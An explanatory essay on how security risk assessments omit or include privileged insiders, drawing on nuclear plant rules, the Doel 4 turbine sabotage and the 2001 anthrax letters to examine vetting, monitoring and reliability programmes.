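# Insider threats in security risk assessment: how privileged insiders are left out and later included

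## Who counts as an insider, and how a risk assessment leaves one out

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. Insiders include employees, contractors, cleaners with a badge, and a supplier's engineer who logs in remotely to service a machine. They can do damage that most outsiders cannot, because they already have access and often know how the security measures work. Organisations that handle dangerous or valuable things, such as nuclear material, pathogens, state secrets, airliners and, more recently, the most capable AI models, have to decide how far to defend themselves against their own staff.

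In a security risk assessment, assessors work out what they want to protect, who might attack it, how likely and how damaging each attack would be, and what to spend on stopping it. They often deal at length with burglars, hackers and terrorists but leave out insiders with privileged access, sometimes without noticing and sometimes after recording the omission and defending it.

### What the official definitions cover

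President Obama created the National Insider Threat Task Force by executive order in October 2011. The task force, co-chaired by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, writes minimum standards for the federal bodies that handle classified information. The US government's 2012 *National Insider Threat Policy* defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", and resources include people, buildings and equipment as well as networks. It defines the insider threat as the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security.

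The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that advises operators of critical infrastructure, uses a broader definition. Its *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as anyone "who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". This includes dismissed employees and people who merely know the company's plans and weak points.

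Other authorities have made wrongdoing part of the definition. For years the UK's national authority for personnel security defined an insider as a person who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. In 2023 it switched to a definition under which "literally everyone" in an organisation is an insider, as Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *I'm Sorry Dave*. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2008 guidance on insider threats defines an insider as an adversary with authorised access. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, object that this wording draws attention away from people who cause harm without malice. Another drawback is that an assessor who uses it has to imagine a traitor before there is anyone to assess. With the broader definition, the assessor starts from the staff list and asks what each person on it could do.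 Nearly all the official definitions, broad or narrow, apply only to people. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, want to extend them to AI systems.

A privileged insider is one whose access lets them change, copy or disable what the organisation most needs to protect, or the controls around it. A hospital receptionist can look up a patient, but the database administrator can export every patient's record and then erase the log of the export. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognises this difference in its standard method for risk assessments. *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline of the method by ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, lists "Trusted Insider" and "Privileged Insider" separately among its sample attackers. In 2014 the White House ordered corrective measures on classified networks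 to reduce what *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), calls the "unique risks associated with privileged users".

American agencies mostly use "insider threat" for deliberate and accidental harm alike, which is confusing because the word "threat" suggests intent. The US Department of Commerce defines "insider risk" in almost the same way. It is clearer to keep "insider threat" for deliberate harm and to use "insider risk" for the chance that an insider's access leads to harm, on purpose or not. Martin and Mercer describe insider risk as the security risk that arises from trusting someone. On that view, an organisation could eliminate it only by giving nobody access to anything, which would stop all work.

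### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

According to CISA, malicious insiders act for gain or out of grievance, and some work with outsiders who have recruited them. Martin and Mercer judge the most dangerous insiders to be recruits directed by a capable foreign service or crime group. Grievance is the better documented motive. Bunn and Sagan cite a 2008 study by Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak of insiders who sabotaged computer systems at infrastructure operators. In 92% of the cases, the sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion, and 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague by their behaviour. Because the study covered only people who attacked, it doesn't show how many other employees had similar setbacks and behaved in similar ways but did nothing.

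Coerced insiders act knowingly but against their will. In 2004 thieves robbed the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland of £26 million. Two managers had to act together to open the vault, so the thieves dressed as police officers, went to two managers' homes and took their families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. CISA's list of insider types includes negligent, accidental, intentional, collusive and third-party insiders, but not coerced ones.

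Careless insiders mean no harm. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who knowingly ignore a rule, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door, from those who make an honest mistake, such as mistyping an email address. Senior people can do either. John Deutch, as director of the CIA, handled highly sensitive classified information on a computer with an insecure internet connection. Roger Johnston, who led a team at Argonne National Laboratory that looked for weaknesses in security systems, thought careless and complacent staff were a bigger danger than malicious ones, partly because they often help outsiders by accident. This is an expert's judgement, not a count, though Bunn and Sagan give it weight. If it is even roughly right, an organisation that only screens its staff for loyalty misses most of its insider risk, because loyal people can still be careless or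 be coerced through threats to their families.

### Where insiders drop out of a threat model

A threat model describes what an organisation protects, which attackers it protects against, what those attackers can do, and what assumptions it makes. Insiders can be left out of the model at four points.

An assessment can leave insiders out of its list of attackers. In NIST's method, assessors set the scope of the assessment, then its assumptions and constraints, and in doing so they may choose anything from a broad set of threat sources to a single one. An assessor who settles on "foreign hackers" has excluded the staff before any analysis begins. Something similar happened with the bodyguards of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. After the army's operation against Sikh separatists at the Golden Temple in June 1984, and a series of death threats, officials put extra guards on her residence.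 The officer in charge of her security said afterwards that the aim had been "to prevent an attack from the outside", and that nobody had foreseen an attempt from within. Two of her own guards killed her that October. An assessment can also include insiders but underestimate them. Bunn and Sagan report that many nuclear security systems plan for only one insider acting alone, although conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in a database that Hoffman and colleagues compiled in 1990 at RAND, a research organisation.

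Risk assessments also leave out insiders who are assumed to be trustworthy. Every threat model has to include some assumptions of trust, such as that the guards are honest or that the administrator who keeps the logs does not edit them. Each assumption removes someone from the list of possible attackers, often because that person passed a background check. Passing a check is weak evidence that someone can be trusted. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests, and at many guarded sites the thieves showed no sign of dishonesty until long after they were hired. In the RAND database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

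An insider who gets through both stages may still be rated so unlikely a threat that the money goes elsewhere. In its *National Risk Estimate* (2013), the Department of Homeland Security said these likelihoods are hard to estimate because nobody can reliably predict what will turn a trusted employee, and because infrastructure operators have little detailed data on past cases that they can share. The department expected operators without such data to underestimate malicious insiders and to spend too little or on the wrong things. It used expert interviews and exercises instead, which help only if the experts don't overlook insiders too. It also admitted that the data did little to explain why the country had not seen a significant rise in insider attacks, and a sceptic could reply that such attacks may really be rare. Bunn and Sagan grant that serious cases are rare in the nuclear world,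 but argue that the possible consequences justify the precautions anyway. Their argument is strong where a single incident could be catastrophic, but much weaker for a firm that stands to lose a customer list.

Finally, the assessors may consider the insider and write that the person is out of scope, meaning that the organisation does not commit to stopping them. The AI developer Anthropic did this with privileged staff in its 2025 security policy.

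### Silent omission and stated exclusion

At the first three points, assessments usually omit insiders without anyone deciding to. Bunn and Sagan trace much of this to morale. Diamond mines and casinos assume that some employees steal and plan accordingly, but intelligence agencies and many nuclear organisations think of their staff as a carefully screened elite. Their managers praise that loyalty so often that they come to see insider trouble as something that happens elsewhere. Managers also show a "halo effect", assuming that an employee they like is trustworthy. One of Mrs Gandhi's killers was her personal favourite among the guards. Officials had suggested moving the Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused, saying she could not claim to be secular while removing people of one community from her house. Her objection was reasonable, because the proposal sorted guards by religion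 and not by anything they had done. But no other proposal dealt with an attack from inside, and nothing replaced this one.

The people who know a system well enough to assess it often have privileged access to it. That makes it awkward for them to list the security administrator as a possible attacker, because the administrator is a colleague, a boss or the assessor. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI, worked in counterintelligence and could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the staff who know most about the defences need the closest review, but those staff are also the least likely to propose it if left to themselves.

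Assessors who state that they are excluding insiders have more respectable reasons. The plainest is that safeguards are a burden, since a second signature slows every job and monitoring takes staff, money and goodwill. Assessors also cite rarity again, this time to argue for spending elsewhere. They may also say that no known defence works, and there is some support for this view. The Department of Homeland Security accepts that even well-prepared sectors face a threat they cannot eliminate, and Martin and Mercer concede that many practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in evidence. Assessors are therefore right not to promise complete protection, but defences are still worth having, because several imperfect barriers can make an insider's task much harder than one would. Bunn and Sagan recommend using several.

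A stated exclusion has a date, an author and a reason, so a regulator or customer can dispute it and the organisation can revisit it when the reason no longer holds. An unstated omission usually comes to light only after an incident. But a published exclusion also shows a foreign intelligence service whom to recruit, and people inside the organisation can come to treat it as permission to leave the problem alone.

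### How the risk grows with headcount

A small calculation shows why rarity is a weaker argument than it looks. Suppose that each privileged person has a chance *p* of turning hostile in a given year. Each stays loyal with probability 1 − *p*. If the *n* people are independent of one another, all of them stay loyal with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one turns is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

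If *p*, the chance that any one privileged person turns hostile in a given year, is 1 in 10,000 (a figure chosen only for illustration), an organisation with 1,000 such people has about a 9.5% chance of at least one hostile insider in a year, and about 63% over ten years. With 50 people, the chance is 0.5% in a year and a little under 5% over ten. A large organisation can therefore expect a hostile insider sooner or later, even though the risk from any one employee is negligible.

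When the chance that at least one privileged person turns is small, it is close to *n* times *p*, so halving the number of privileged people helps about as much as halving the chance that each one turns. Reducing the number is easier. An employer can cut the group from 1,000 to 50 through administrative changes, and anyone can check the result by counting. To get the same benefit from better vetting, the employer would have to bring *p* down to 1 in 200,000, and it could not tell whether it had succeeded.

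The independence assumption is doubtful. A round of redundancies or a political crisis can turn several people hostile at once, and a recruiter who has won over one member of a team may try the next. If *p* stays the same, shared causes like these make years with two or more hostile insiders more common than the formula suggests, and years with at least one somewhat rarer. The formula gives only about a 0.5% chance a year of two or more among the 1,000, and those two would still have to find each other. An organisation that has staff check each other in pairs should not rely on that figure, because it assumes independence.

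The sum also leaves out coerced and careless insiders. It doesn't show whether a hostile person would succeed or how much harm would follow, and it treats *p* as fixed even though a more valuable secret attracts more determined recruiters.

### The basic measures

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program holds only the permissions its work needs. It reduces *n* for each thing worth protecting. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) already recommended it, along with extra caution with system administrators.

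How long access lasts also matters. Standing access stays in force whether or not a task needs it, so an engineer who has it can copy the payroll database on any night of the year. Time-limited access is granted on request for one task and then expires. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust recommends it under the trade name "just-in-time access" in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). His company sells access-control software, so he has an interest in recommending it, but a stolen or misused permission is still less useful if it expires in two hours. Someone does have to review the requests properly. Access should also end when the job does, and the day of departure needs particular care because many saboteurs had just been dismissed or involved in a dispute. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) notes that CISA's September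 2026 revision of its guide for employers adds material on involuntary departures.

Under a two-person rule, at least two authorised people must perform or approve a sensitive act, so a lone malicious insider has to recruit or deceive a second person. The rule also catches some honest mistakes, if the second person actually checks. The thieves who robbed the Northern Bank got round its two-person rule by coercing both managers.

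Vetting means checking a person's record, finances, conduct or health before granting access. Re-vetting repeats those checks afterwards, either at fixed intervals (periodic) or through automated alerts (continuous), because people can fall into debt, divorce or be convicted of a crime after the first check. The Task Force's minimum standards provide for continued evaluation of cleared staff, using information such as foreign travel, foreign contacts and financial disclosures. These checks aim at *p*, but they do little about coercion, since someone with a clean record can still be coerced.

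Monitoring means recording what insiders do and looking for signs of misuse. The same standards require federal agencies to be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks, and cleared employees must sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring. Misuse is hard to spot because an insider's harmful act can look just like ordinary work. Mika Aalto of the security company Hoxhunt told SecureWorld that the job was like finding "needles in boxes of needles" rather than needles in haystacks.

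Colleagues sometimes notice what software cannot, and the Department of Homeland Security thought they might be best at detecting insider threats, but somebody has to act on what they notice. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of peers and supervisors for years. His formal evaluations stayed positive, partly because removing an officer was slow and laborious and he was due to move to another base. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each wrongly believed that the other was watching his emails to a suspected terrorist. In November 2009 he shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in Texas.

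## Nuclear plants: designing security against their own staff

Nuclear regulators included insiders in their threat model decades ago. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, sets a "design basis threat", a general description of the attackers that it requires a plant's security to defeat "with high assurance". The design basis threat has been in federal regulations since 1979. Its wording matters a lot because plant owners must defend against everything in the description but may leave anything worse to others.

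### How the US rule describes insiders

An older version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covered insiders in two ways. Plants had to expect that outside attackers might have help from "a knowledgeable individual", who could pass on information, open doors, disable alarms or join in the violence. They also had to plan for an insider as a separate threat, "including an employee (in any position)". Under that wording, an assessor could not exempt the head of security or a trusted control-room operator.

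The NRC tightened its security requirements after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2003 it issued an order on who may enter plants, and in April it issued orders revising the design basis threat. Plants rewrote their security plans, and the NRC finished approving them in October 2004, according to *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). The NRC (2005) proposed writing the April orders into the general regulation and published the final rule in *Design Basis Threat* (2007).

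The current wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, is shorter. Outside attackers may have "knowledgeable inside assistance", active or passive, and "an internal threat" is listed separately. Some licensees need not plan for attackers' vehicles or for vehicle bombs, but the same paragraph does not exempt any of them from planning for the internal threat. Unlike the old text, which described help from one individual, the current text does not specify a number. On paper, this removes an excuse for planning around a single insider, a habit Bunn and Sagan criticized. Outsiders cannot check whether plants prepare for two insiders working together, because the NRC keeps the details of the security plans secret.

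The NRC also openly excluded some attacks from those that plants must defend against. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that in 2007 the NRC resisted calls to make plants defend against the deliberate crash of a large aircraft, or against 19 attackers, the number thought to have taken part in the 2001 attacks. It excluded aircraft on the grounds that other federal bodies, including the military, deal with threats from the air. It is fair to exclude a threat that somebody else is responsible for stopping. The same reason would not justify excluding insiders, because the military cannot stop a technician from opening the wrong valve.

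### Access, authority and knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives governments non-binding advice on security at nuclear sites. Its 2008 guide treated every insider as an adversary. The 2020 revision, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, defines an insider as anyone with authorised access who "could commit" or assist a malicious act, and reserves "insider adversary" for someone who does so knowingly. The IAEA therefore asks assessors to consider vendors, firefighters and even the regulator's inspectors. It also recommends that governments describe any credible insider threat in their design basis threat.

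According to the IAEA, an insider has at least one of three advantages over an outsider: access, authority or knowledge. Access can be physical or through a computer network. Authority covers the tasks insiders may carry out and the orders they may give. Knowledge covers the site, its routines and its defences. One of these advantages can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who seldom visits the plant could issue a false delivery order and have nuclear material sent to the wrong place.

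Insiders can also choose their moment, such as a maintenance shutdown, and can spread the act over months. In what the IAEA calls "protracted theft", an employee repeatedly takes amounts too small for the instruments to detect, or falsifies the records to cover the loss. Outsiders can rarely count on getting in repeatedly.

The guide divides insider adversaries by what they are willing to do. Passive insiders only supply information to another attacker. Active insiders take part, for example by ignoring an alarm or opening a door, and may be non-violent or violent. The IAEA expects passive insiders to stop if they are likely to be identified. Active, non-violent insiders may accept that somebody will detect the act, as long as nobody can trace it to them. Cameras and personal badges should therefore deter both, while a violent insider may call for armed guards. These are working assumptions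 for people who design tests and exercises, and the IAEA warns that a non-violent insider may turn violent. The guide also includes the "unwitting insider", whom an adversary exploits, for example through a malicious link in an email. It does not cover employees who do damage through carelessness with no adversary involved.

### How an insider changes the calculation

The IAEA, like Bunn and Sagan, recommends several layers of protection. A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which layers they are. Suppose that a plant has five: a fence, a gate search, a badge reader, a camera and an alarm on the equipment itself. Each detects half of the intruders who reach it, and they work independently of one another. An intruder gets past all five unseen with probability 0.5^5, or 1 in 32. The plant therefore detects

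1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

of intruders. An employee with a valid badge passes the first three layers every morning as part of the job. Only the camera and the alarm are left, and together they detect

1 − 0.5^2 = 75%.

The plant misses one insider in four, eight times the rate for outsiders, which is one in 32. A second fence would raise detection of outsiders to more than 98% but leave detection of insiders at 75%. To detect 97% of insiders, the plant would have to raise the detection rate of each of its two inner layers from 50% to about 82%, or add three more inner layers that each detect 50%. An assessor who had listed only outsiders would conclude that the plant was already well protected and might well recommend the fence.

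The same arithmetic applies when an insider helps a raid. If the insider switches off two of the five layers, the remaining three detect 87.5% of the raiders.

The weak assumption is again that the layers are independent. If one technician maintains both the camera and the alarm, that technician may be able to disable both. A thief who repeatedly takes amounts below the instruments' threshold faces a detection rate near zero at that layer, not one half. The calculation also counts every detection as a success, however late it comes.

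### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 somebody opened a valve by hand at Doel 4, a reactor near Antwerp in Belgium. The valve was part of a system for quickly draining the steam turbine's 65,000 litres of lubricating oil in case of fire, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. Whoever opened it also turned the valve's sign round so that it still read "closed", the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported. The oil drained away in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. Alarms sounded, but the staff could not stop the turbine in time and its shaft seized. The reactor shut down automatically.

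The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant and exposed nobody to radiation. AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014) reported that contractors in Germany repaired the 1,700-tonne turbine for €30 million. BRF puts the total cost of the repair and the outage at just under €140 million. Soon after the incident, the operator, Electrabel, expected to lose up to €40 million a month, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). At that rate, the four-and-a-half-month outage would have cost about €180 million before any repairs, so either the forecast was too high or the two figures include different costs.

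The usual method of assessment would probably rank an oil valve on a turbine low as a target. The US rule concerns radiological sabotage, and the IAEA advises operators to identify sabotage targets by the radioactive release that an attack could cause. A plant can therefore follow the method properly and still leave an insider able to do nine figures' worth of damage.

Early evidence pointed to an insider. Belgium's nuclear regulator concluded that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention", Nuclear Engineering International (2014) reported, and Electrabel said that no outsider had got in. The investigators decided that the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. They could not identify the person, partly because there was no camera near the valve. The badge system also did not match each person's access to their work, which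 left too many possible suspects, as BRF recounts from the newspaper *L'Echo*. The investigating magistrate finished after about seven years without charging anyone. The authorities closed the file in 2022 without establishing who was responsible or why.

Federal prosecutors had taken over the case because of a possible terrorist motive. The Brussels Times reported in *Sharia4Belgium one of the accused worked on the Doel nuclear site* that a contractor's technician who checked welds at Doel, with access to its most secure areas, had left to fight in Syria in 2012. He left well over a year before the sabotage, and nothing links him to it. In a book published ten years after the sabotage, the energy expert Alex Polfliet points to two earlier sabotage attempts on pumps and to about 60 staff who lost their jobs over security concerns in the months after the Doel sabotage. BRF replies that this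 is worrying but proves nothing, and that nobody ever claimed responsibility. A resentful employee would fit the evidence equally well.

The regulator imposed new measures on all Belgian nuclear plants, including many more cameras, changes to the badge system and a two-person ("four eyes") rule for entering certain areas, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. Electrabel adds in *Doel 4* that it has put extra locks on major installations and closed some areas to staff altogether. An employee's badge does not bypass these inner layers of security, and several of them would have made the 2014 act harder to commit or easier to trace. Two colluding employees could still satisfy the four-eyes rule.

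### What Bunn and Sagan conclude

Doel fits a wider pattern. Bunn and Sagan reported in 2014 that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone covertly took bulk material and nobody noticed it was missing. Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were responsible for these thefts too, which is reasonable but unproven. Outsiders could still be a threat, because fences and guards may be the reason no raid has succeeded.

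Insiders have also carried out sabotage. One placed explosives directly on a reactor's steel pressure vessel head and set them off. Bunn and Sagan think this person, like many others, wanted to send management a message, not spread radioactivity. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same access.

In their guide, Bunn and Sagan present ten lessons as mistakes to avoid. Seven are familiar by now: assuming that insider trouble happens only elsewhere, trusting background checks, misreading warning signs, ruling out conspiracies, relying on a single measure, neglecting grievances, and forgetting people who do harm unintentionally. The other three are overlooking that insiders may have learned how to get round the defences, assuming that staff follow the security rules, and having no plan to limit the damage when prevention fails. At Doel, for example, an earlier warning of the falling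 oil level might have saved the turbine.

The lessons come from failures, so they cannot show how often organisations made the same mistakes without an incident. Better data would help, but Bunn and Sagan found no security equivalent to the reports of safety incidents that nuclear operators routinely exchange through the IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

### What US plants now check, and how often

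The current US rule on vetting nuclear plant staff is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (July 2026 version). It covers everyone with unescorted access, anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even from another site, and the officials who decide on access. Before granting access, a plant must verify the person's identity, look into their work history, credit, criminal record and reputation, and have them psychologically assessed. It must repeat the checks after granting access.

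| Check | Most people with unescorted access | Sensitive jobs, such as armed guards, reactor operators, security managers and network administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record and credit history | Within 5 years of the last check | Within 3 years, or sooner if the plant decides |
| Psychological reassessment | No fixed interval | Within 5 years |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year |
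| Refresher training in behavioural observation | About every 12 months | About every 12 months |

If a plant misses a deadline for the re-checks or the review, it must withdraw the person's access until it has caught up.

Behavioural observation means watching for conduct that could signal a danger to the plant. Under an older version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, supervisors and managers did this. Now everyone in the programme must report worrying behaviour by anyone else in it, and newcomers must pass an examination on what to look for. Reports go to a reviewing official, who must suspend or end a person's access during the inquiry if there is reason to doubt their reliability. Staff must also promptly report their own arrests, charges and convictions, and the official must reconsider their access on the day the report arrives.

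These duties fill some of the gap between re-checks. If an employee falls heavily into debt at a random point in a five-year cycle, the next credit check is on average two and a half years away, or a year and a half for someone in a sensitive job. The continuous vetting that US agencies now use for cleared staff aims to shorten that wait. The self-reporting clause does not require the employee to mention the debt until it leads to a court case, so until then the plant depends on a colleague or supervisor noticing a change. Colleagues may prefer to keep quiet, particularly when a friend could lose their job over a report. The rule allows for mistaken reports by letting anyone who loses access have an impartial internal review, but they stay locked out while it runs.

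Each plant keeps a list of the people who may enter each of its vital areas unescorted, limited to those with a continuing need to work there. A manager who directs their work must update and re-approve the list at least every 31 days, the shortest interval in the rule. Such a list would have given the investigators at Doel a smaller group to question, provided the plant had counted its turbine hall as a vital area.

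## Biological laboratories after the 2001 anthrax letters

American nuclear regulators included insiders in their threat model decades before the regulators of dangerous pathogens did. The US government lists as "select agents" the bacteria, viruses and toxins that could severely threaten the health of people, animals or plants. Before 2001 the rules on them "largely focused on shipping", according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Anyone who sent or received a select agent had to register and report each transfer. A laboratory that kept a stock and never shipped it did not have to register, and the rules required no check on the people who worked with it. This suited a threat model in which the attacker was an outsider trying to order a culture and staff who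 already had one were trusted.

### The letters and the flask

In September and October 2001 somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. The notes inside were written as if by Islamist terrorists. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died, two of them postal workers, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated sorting centre stayed shut until March 2005.

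Investigators at first considered foreign governments and terrorist groups as well as lone attackers. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland had held since the early 1980s. The FBI identified 15 American and three foreign laboratories that had the strain and collected 1,070 samples from their cultures. Some spores from the letters grew into colonies with an unusual texture or colour, and scientists developed tests for four of the mutations responsible. By 2007 eight of the samples had tested positive, and investigators had used laboratory records to trace all eight to one flask at USAMRIID, labelled RMR-1029.

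Bruce Ivins, one of the country's leading anthrax researchers, had prepared the flask of spores in 1997 for vaccine tests and kept it in his laboratory's walk-in refrigerator. The Department of Justice concluded that he had posted the letters and acted alone. He had spent nights and weekends alone in the laboratory just before each mailing, which he did at no other time and could not explain. He was among the few people able to make spores as pure as those in the letters. He also feared that the army would end his vaccine programme, which the attacks then revived.

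His job also let him interfere with the inquiry. The Department of Justice calls the samples he gave the FBI from the flask in 2002 "questionable". A few months after the attacks, he tested his building for anthrax without permission, found it only in his own work area, cleaned it up and did not report it. His log of the flask, which originally held about a litre, left about 220 millilitres unaccounted for before the attacks.

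Even a perfect log would have been of limited use. Whoever sent the letters had grown fresh spores from the parent material, and as the NSABB points out, a tiny sample of most select agents can be grown into a large quantity. Stealing a few drops of spores may therefore leave no measurable gap in the stock, unlike stealing a kilogram of uranium.

### Doubts about Ivins's guilt

Ivins took a fatal overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice reported that investigators found no fingerprints or hairs on the envelopes, and that the fibres they did find matched nothing collected in their searches. Investigators also compared marks on the letters with copies from photocopiers in or near every laboratory known to hold the virulent strain, and found no match. They had earlier suspected Steven Hatfill, a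 former USAMRIID researcher whose work had given him access to the Ames strain and who had filled several prescriptions for an anthrax antibiotic in 2001. The public learned in 2002 that he was under investigation, but the FBI later ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept.

The case against Ivins therefore depends heavily on the link to the flask and on ruling out everyone else who could have used it. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, examined the link in its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Its committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain but found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). This finding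 contradicts the FBI's more confident claims about its genetic tests, but it does not clear Ivins, because the council did not assess the fingerprint, handwriting or behavioural evidence.

The case for ruling out other suspects is also open to question. Ivins had given material from the flask to colleagues and two other American laboratories. Investigators reconstructed 14 withdrawals that he had not logged and looked into each recipient, but they could not rule out that someone had taken a small amount without leaving a record.

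In 2009, at the Justice Department's request, the chief judge of the federal court in Washington authorised a panel of nine psychiatrists and other experts to review the case, CBS News reported. The panel found the FBI's case persuasive, and the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) suggested that the panel's review might be the closest substitute for a trial. It is a poor substitute because the panel mostly had to rely on the investigators' files, which a defence lawyer could have challenged. Ivins is the most likely culprit on the published evidence, but his guilt is unproven.

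The rules had a gap whether or not he sent the letters. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the Ames strain since its discovery in Texas in 1981, so the spores almost certainly came from a laboratory stock that someone with access took or passed on.

### What the federal check can see

Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred several categories of people from having select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 added more categories and required every laboratory that possessed or used the agents to register. Under the resulting rules, each person with access must pass a "security risk assessment". In this field, the term means a check on one individual, not a study of threats to a site.

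Applicants give fingerprints and answer questions about crime, drugs, mental health and military service, and the FBI searches federal databases. The law excludes anyone convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also excludes fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people committed to a mental institution and anyone dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. Most citizens of countries that sponsor terrorism are excluded too, as are people whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of certain terrorist links or of working for a foreign power. Approval originally lasted five years, but a 2012 rule change cut the maximum to three. Between checks, the FBI receives an automatic notice if an approved person is arrested, and by 2009 it had begun rechecking names about every six months.

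By then the government had refused 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6%. The NSABB took the low rate as a sign that employers were already screening out unsuitable people. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) pointed out that it could equally mean the check was too lenient. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 succeeded. Because an appeal could correct only factual errors, this suggests that at least one refusal in nine was based on a mistake.

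The check is good at finding facts recorded in a database, but it misses much else. It does not disqualify people for depression, bipolar disorder, voluntary treatment, or a voluntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. It does not cover debts, and a burglary shows up only if the police or prosecutors act on it.

Most of Ivins's history fell into these gaps. According to the Department of Justice, he had twice burgled the houses of a student sorority he was obsessed with. In court papers, one of his therapists described homicidal threats going back to graduate school and said an earlier psychiatrist had called him homicidal. The behavioural panel concluded that information about his disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record" had anyone pursued it, as quoted in Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable*. The panel believed this history should have barred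 him from working with dangerous pathogens.

The panel went further and said that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). It reached this conclusion with hindsight and with psychiatric records that investigators had needed a court order to obtain. Its criticism of the failure to follow up his history is easier to defend, because it would hold even if somebody else had mailed the letters.

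### The dispute over reliability programmes

After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, officials considered requiring a personnel reliability programme at every laboratory with select agents. Such programmes began in nuclear and chemical weapons work. They may combine background interviews, medical and psychological examinations, drug tests, lie detector tests and credit checks. They usually repeat some of these checks and require staff to report problems in themselves and their colleagues. They appeal mainly because they can reveal illness, debt and changes in behaviour that a search of criminal databases would miss.

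In December 2008 a working group of the NSABB presented the aims of an "optimal" programme for everyone with unescorted access. Five months later the board advised against a compulsory national programme, because it had found little evidence that the extra tests could identify an insider threat and no objective way to turn their results into a decision. A credit check, for example, would reveal large debts among graduate students but little about their honesty. The National Research Council found no "silver bullet" among the available tests, and warned that any test sensitive enough to catch very rare offenders would also fail many innocent people. It cited research that found mental illness is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population.

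Both bodies worried about losing staff. The NSABB expected intrusive checks to lead talented young researchers to choose other fields. Some research might also leave universities or move to countries with looser rules, which would slow vaccine development in the United States. The board suggested that isolating these scientists from their peers could increase the insider risk, and it judged that a national programme might do more harm than the insiders it was meant to stop.

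The objection about prediction is the better supported of the two. The board gave no figures for how many researchers would leave, and the National Research Council found no clear evidence that intrusive screening changes how people behave once they are hired. The board also argued from history that the insider risk was small, which is fair about frequency but gives little indication of how much damage one person can do. It had received no briefing on what the anthrax investigation had revealed about personnel reliability, although that investigation had prompted the debate.

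The board and the National Research Council both preferred to rely on attentive managers and on colleagues who report worrying behaviour. The board based this largely on what experts had told it, so it accepted weaker evidence for its own remedy than it demanded of the programmes. The National Research Council had a stronger argument, because research on past insider attacks shows that few people act spontaneously and that many give signs beforehand. Untrained colleagues are likely to miss these signs, and a check every five years can easily miss them too.

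The behavioural panel's 2011 report partly answered the 2009 objections. Its 14 recommendations included closer scrutiny of employees' medical records, with consent to release them as a condition of a security clearance (Washington Times, 2011). According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that there is a "bioterrorist profile", a set of traits that identifies a future attacker. Reviewing a record of past threats and break-ins is less ambitious than predicting violence from a personality test, so those objections are weaker against it.

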